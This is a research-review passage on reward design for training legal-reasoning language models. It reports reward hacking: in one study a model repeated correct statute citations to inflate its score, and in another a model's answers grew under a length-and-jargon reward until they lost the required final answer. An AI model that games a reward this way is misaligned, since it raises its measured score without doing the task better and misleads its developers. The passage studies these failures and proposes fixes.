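In *Towards Better Legal Reasoning LLMs*, Hu, Xiao and colleagues (2026) turned the statute measure from LegalHalBench into a reward that penalises citing one law's text under another law's name. Training with GRPO raised the reward from 0.542 to 0.934, but the score for applying the right provisions barely changed, from 0.667 to 0.669.

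The model had learned to repeat its correct citations. The average number of citations per answer rose from 3.2 to 12.5, and the model mentioned each correct, relevant statute almost five times. This repetition can raise the score without removing any errors. An answer with two correct and two wrong citations scores 0.5, but repeating the correct ones until they make up 18 of 20 citations raises the score to 0.9.

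To prevent this repetition, the researchers switch off a reward when it stops improving results on a separate set of questions, then return to the best earlier version of the model. This kept citations to 4.3 per answer and raised the score for applying the right provisions to 0.681. Counting each distinct citation only once would be simpler, but they did not test it.

Rewards that don't check citations can do more damage. Sahoo and Shenk (2026), in *Better Call Reward*, rewarded a model for the number of citations, legal jargon and length. On 320 yes-or-no legal questions, its accuracy fell from 50% to 7%, almost entirely because it stopped giving a final answer in the required form. Judging by the training logs, this probably happened because the model's answers grew until they reached the length limit, which cut off the last line, where the answer belonged. Sahoo and Shenk instead describe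 it as strategic abstention. In a separate audit, all the case names they extracted passed a format check for plausibility, so they recommend checking citations against a database before rewarding them.

A database used to penalize false citations during training must be nearly complete. Ovcharov checked the same 400 answers against two versions of a database of Ukrainian court citations. About 15–21% of the models' statute citations appeared false when checked against the smaller version, compared with 0.1–1.1% for the larger one. All 54 citations that the smaller database flagged named real articles. Training with a penalty based on that database would have discouraged the model from citing real but less common provisions.

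A language model can also judge the citations, as in *Unilaw-R1* (2025), where the criteria include the accuracy of article numbers and their content. But a judge that isn't given the text of the law could confuse the same laws as the model it is grading and reward the error.

None of these rewards has a separate penalty for citing the wrong instrument. A developer could add one to the Ontario scoring rule by giving a quarter point for the right instrument with the wrong section. Citing the wrong instrument would still score zero, so it would be penalised more than citing a neighbouring section of the right one.
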